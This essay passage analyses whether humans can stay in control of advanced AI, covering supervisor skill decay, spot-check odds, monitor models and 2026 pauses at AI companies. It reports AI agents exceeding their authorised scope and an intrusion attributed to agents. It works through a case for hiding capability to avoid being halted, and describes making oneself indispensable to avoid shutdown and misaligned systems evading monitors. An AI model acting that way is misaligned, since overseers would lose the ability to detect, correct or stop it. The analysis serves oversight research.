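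People also deal with companies that are far more competent than any single customer. A phone company employs engineers and lawyers whose work its customers couldn't do, yet the customers can leave if it treats them badly. AI Impacts suggests that people could similarly keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. This could work well where people can recognise bad service. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users preferred flattering AI models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. In other research it cites, users gave good ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Customers who can't tell that a product is harming them won't leave because of the harm. Companies also need customers' money, whereas a fully independent AI might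 not need users at all.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems would be "subservient to us" because people set their goals and have no reason to give them a desire to dominate. He argued that humans want influence because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary, have no such drive. The interviewer replied that this difference was why humans, and not orangutans, are the dominant species.

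LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule. But developers set a system's goals by training it, and it may learn goals they didn't intend. A system could also come into conflict with people without wanting power over them. For example, it may break a security rule that keeps it from finishing a task.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, predicts in a set of slides titled *AI as Normal Technology* that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He therefore expects people to stay in control. The essay "AI as Normal Technology", which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor as part of the same project, compares AI to earlier inventions such as electricity. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan expects similar changes with AI to take decades too.

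In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI speeds up the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work, so people have more to decide and deliver. He also finds that over about two years, AI models became much more capable but only 5 or 10 percentage points more reliable, which means they still need someone to watch them.

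Radiology fits this account so far. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

However, these examples involve machines that still lack some human abilities. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what will be left for them once machines replace mental work too. A crane operator is useful because the crane can't determine where to put the load. If it could, and rarely got it wrong, the operator would add little except the authority to stop it.

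Narayanan accepts that AI might become impossible to control in the distant future, so his forecast for the next few decades does not contradict the pessimistic argument about machines that can do everything. He also doesn't expect people to keep control without effort. He thinks AI owning and running companies would be a disaster for dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned, and that people should use policy to prevent it.

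### Oversight is work

Supervising machines takes time and skill, so people who stayed in charge by doing it themselves would still be working. They could hand the supervision to other machines, but someone would then have to make sure that those machines were doing it properly.

If people supervise automated systems, the economy still needs those people as long as the machines would make costly mistakes without them. Premise 2 would be false for that period, and the supervisors could have real leverage. But if output would stay the same without them, they would have jobs but no leverage, like the compulsory operators in a power station.

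A few people could also do all the supervising. If 100,000 irreplaceable experts supervised all the world's machines, they or their employers would control a chokepoint, and most other people would have no say.

Supervision might not have to be a job. Citizens already supervise their governments by voting every few years and sometimes serving on juries, which takes little of their time. Retired people could supervise machines in the same way. But voters depend on auditors, journalists and prosecutors who investigate full time, and without them would often not know what to vote against. A retired population would still need some people or machines to do that work.

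People could also have far more decisions to check than they can manage. Christiano imagines 7 billion people supervising machines that do the work of 7 trillion, or 1,000 machine workers per person. If every machine worker makes one important decision a minute and checking a decision takes a minute, a supervisor can check one decision in 1,000. Random checks at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a system at least once if it broke a rule 1,000 times, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single act, such as handing control of a weapon to someone else. Spot checks can therefore discourage repeated misconduct, as tax audits do, but they offer little protection against one irreversible act.

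AI Impacts lists the argument that very rapid change would leave people too little time to make meaningful choices, and gives the reply that AI could also speed up human participation. For instance, an AI could point out the ten most worrying decisions of the day to a human supervisor, though the supervisor would have to trust it to choose the right ones.

### Saying what people want

Even if machines did all the supervising, they might need people to tell them what to aim for. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar argue this in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*. They expect the last human job to be "human feedback provider", someone who helps AI understand exactly what people want and when, after AI has replaced every other occupation, including surgeons, judges and psychologists. They imagine AI learning how much salt to put in each mouthful of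 a meal, which it could do only by running experiments on the person eating. They think this job will end too, once a computer understands people completely.

The job of telling an AI what people want would give humans much less power than it seems to. They could be useful without having any authority, as farm horses were. An AI that didn't care what people wanted would have no use for the information, so humans couldn't gain leverage by withholding it. If the AI did care, its alignment would keep them safe, whether or not they had the job.

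Conversely, people could stay in charge even if they no longer had to tell machines what they want. A king whose servants know all his tastes doesn't have to order his dinner, but he can still dismiss them. To keep control, people need the authority to change what machines do, whether or not their advice is still useful.

### Whether supervisors stay competent

Authority over an automated system is of little use to supervisors who can't recognise its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), she argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, deprives them of the practice those tasks require, and makes them monitor a machine for long periods, which people do badly.

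Bainbridge also expected the problem to get worse with each generation. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), she wrote that the automated systems of her day were perhaps "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A generation that had never worked could not be expected to have those skills either.

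#### Pilots and doctors

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This is worrying because supervising automation depends more on that kind of thinking than on skill at the controls.

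Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. The amount of recent flying predicted how well they did better than total flying experience. The study didn't assign pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

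The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 colonoscopies done before AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors missed growths they would previously have found.

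Gan and Gan point out that the doctors may have made less effort or seen different patients after the change, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Less effort would be almost as bad for people who rely on such doctors as a backup, but it would be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

#### Students and software developers

People who learn a skill with AI may never acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students unrestricted access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students did better than others during practice, but on a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites this result alongside a review of many experiments. In the review, people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, especially when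 the AI was better than the person.

The second finding gives employers a reason to remove the human supervisor. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time and a doctor who can overrule it lowers that to 93 per cent. Removing the doctor would save money and lives. But these experiments measure average accuracy, and supervision may be most valuable in rare cases where the AI is pursuing something other than what people want. A 2-point loss in accuracy could be worth accepting if the doctor would notice such a case.

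Software developers are among the first people to supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. According to research they cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) says that someone can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while checking the details only superficially. A record of approvals therefore doesn't prove that anyone was supervising.

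Bad supervision could also make later AI systems worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training may reinforce careless work if tired users approve it. Their position paper brings together other people's findings, some of which come from developers' accounts of their own experience.

Laws that require human supervision don't keep automated systems in check by themselves. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. He concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can legitimize flawed systems and create a false sense of security.

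#### Keeping people in practice

A better automated checker can leave people less able to take over from it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers in practice. Practice is worth less while the checker is catching most errors, so an organisation with a better checker pays for less practice. The table shows two cases from their illustration.

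| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation in the second column expects its staff to lose skill and accepts this because, on average, practice isn't worth it. When the checker fails, the organisation starts retraining them, and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods. That is fast enough for a software company dealing with minor bugs, but too slow against an AI that waits for the checker to fail before misbehaving.

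Organisations can keep more skill in reserve. If skill fades by 10 per cent each period and training takes four periods to take effect, an organisation has to start with about 37 per cent more skill than it needs. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure would raise costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker, but would add no cost with the two weaker ones. Reviewers can also become more suspicious. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5, the share of errors they catch when the best checker fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

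Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. Licensed reactor operators in the United States have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But enforcement can be patchy. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

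These examples show that people can keep up a skill that machines have mostly taken over. But pilots practise a task that people can do, whereas no amount of practice would let a person judge every move of a chess program that is far better than any human player. The person can still see who wins, and supervisors could likewise judge many AI systems by their results. This works only if bad results appear early enough for someone to correct them.

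### Machines that check machines

If people can't do all the checking, other machines will have to do some of it. LeCun expects well-behaved AI to stop badly behaved AI, as police and armies stop dangerous people. Mohseni works out how effective the police would have to be. In his model, aligned AI systems leave humans a share *x_a* of the resources they control. Misaligned systems leave humans nothing, so they have more resources with which to multiply. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of what it has. Misaligned systems spread if

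*σq* < *x_a*,

meaning that the average penalty is smaller than what aligned systems give up for people. A penalty can be any loss, including developers retiring the system or customers leaving it.

Suppose aligned systems leave humans a fifth of their resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of what those systems have. Suppose also that both kinds multiply each round in proportion to what they keep. Aligned systems keep 80 per cent and misaligned ones keep 75 per cent on average, so the misaligned ones gradually disappear. If misaligned systems get better at hiding and monitors catch only 30 per cent of them, they keep 85 per cent on average and grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 76 rounds.

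If the monitors are drawn from the AI population they watch, and the misaligned ones report nothing, detection gets worse as misaligned systems become more common. The tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − *x_a*/(*σq₀*), where *q₀* is the chance of detection when all the monitors are aligned. With the first set of numbers, this is 20 per cent. Misaligned systems die out if their share is below the tipping point and take over if it is above. Such monitoring could therefore work well for years and then fail completely, for example if a faulty update made a quarter of all systems misaligned at once.

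Monitoring is easier if people need less. If aligned systems had to give up only 1 per cent of their resources to humans, monitors could protect that arrangement by catching one misaligned system in 25 and taking half of what it had. So quite weak enforcement could be enough in a very rich economy, at least if people wanted only a comfortable life.

The condition applies only if AI systems spread faster when they keep more resources. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and they can retire one that misbehaves even if it is productive. Keeping more resources would be more likely to help AI systems spread if they could buy computing power and run copies of themselves.

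Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. The monitors could be people, or separately developed AI systems that people check. Using AI monitors would require far fewer human supervisors, because someone who can't follow 1,000 machines might be able to test ten monitors thoroughly. But those few supervisors would have to be competent and independent, and everyone else would depend on them.

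### Stopping AI in 2026

Several AI systems did things they were not permitted to do in 2026, which tested whether people could still stop them. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters reported the same month that the company had shelved the release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

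People at these companies could still stop their systems and were willing to, despite strong competition. This is good evidence against the view that humans had already lost control. However, the systems also did things that nobody had authorised, which supports step 3 of the argument from inferiority.

The companies did not always notice in time. According to OpenAI's report on an intrusion in July, the company learned about a week after it ended that its own agents were probably responsible. People stopped those systems only after the harm was done. Stopping a system late is enough when the damage is limited and repairable, as it was here, but would not be if the system's first serious violation were decisive.

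A small number of executives and engineers decided on the pauses, and most people had no part in the decisions. The pauses suggest that such a small group could still prevail over its machines, but they provide very little evidence about whether humans in general could.

If companies stop AI systems regularly, the systems may have a reason to hide what would get them stopped. Mohseni considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose such an AI gains 100 points if it is allowed to continue, loses 10 by hiding its ability, and is exposed by tests 30 per cent of the time. It gets nothing by being open and can expect 60 points by hiding. An aligned AI that values continuing, perhaps because it expects to do good, has the same incentive. People would then learn nothing from the tests about which systems to halt.

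He therefore advises against basing a halt on capability alone. The 2026 decisions at OpenAI were mainly responses to what systems had done. That is a better rule in this respect because an aligned system would have nothing to hide, although a misaligned one would still have a reason to hide its misconduct.

### The cost of switching off

Pausing these systems is less disruptive now than it could be later. A company that interrupts training or withholds a model loses money and time, but hospitals and food deliveries keep running because they don't yet depend on the model.

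*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how that could change. Companies would need more and more AI to keep pace with what AI had made possible, and people would lose the skills to do the work themselves. Switching AI off would then do too much harm, which is one of the situations on GideonF's list. A country would also hesitate to switch off its automated defences while others kept theirs. The paper compares AI to power grids, which societies can't shut off without immense harm.

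The comparison between AI and power grids is less alarming than it is meant to be. People have depended on electricity for a century without becoming subordinate to it, because a grid has no aims of its own. Its operators can also shut down one part while the rest keeps running. Dependence on AI would threaten human dominance only if the systems, or the people who controlled them, had aims that others wanted to stop.

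The more people depended on AI, the stronger the evidence of danger they would need before switching it off. Suppose an AI disaster would do a country 100 units of harm and switching off its AI would do 1. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. If the country comes to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do 50 units of harm, the chance of disaster would have to be above 50 per cent. Meanwhile, its human supervisors might have become worse at finding evidence of danger.

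An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could do so without resisting, by making itself useful in as many hospitals and water systems as possible. Its developer and customers would also want it to be useful, so it would be hard to tell whether it was trying to become indispensable or just doing a good job.

Governments and companies can make switching off an AI system less disruptive. They can keep an older model ready, use systems from several developers, and make sure they can shut down one service at a time. Replacing a misbehaving system with another AI is much less disruptive than going without, provided the two don't share the same fault. Hospitals and power companies could also run without AI for a few days each year, as they already test their emergency generators. These drills would show what still worked and give staff some of the practice that Bainbridge's operators lacked. But the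 organizations would have to pay every year for people and equipment that a more efficient competitor would do without.
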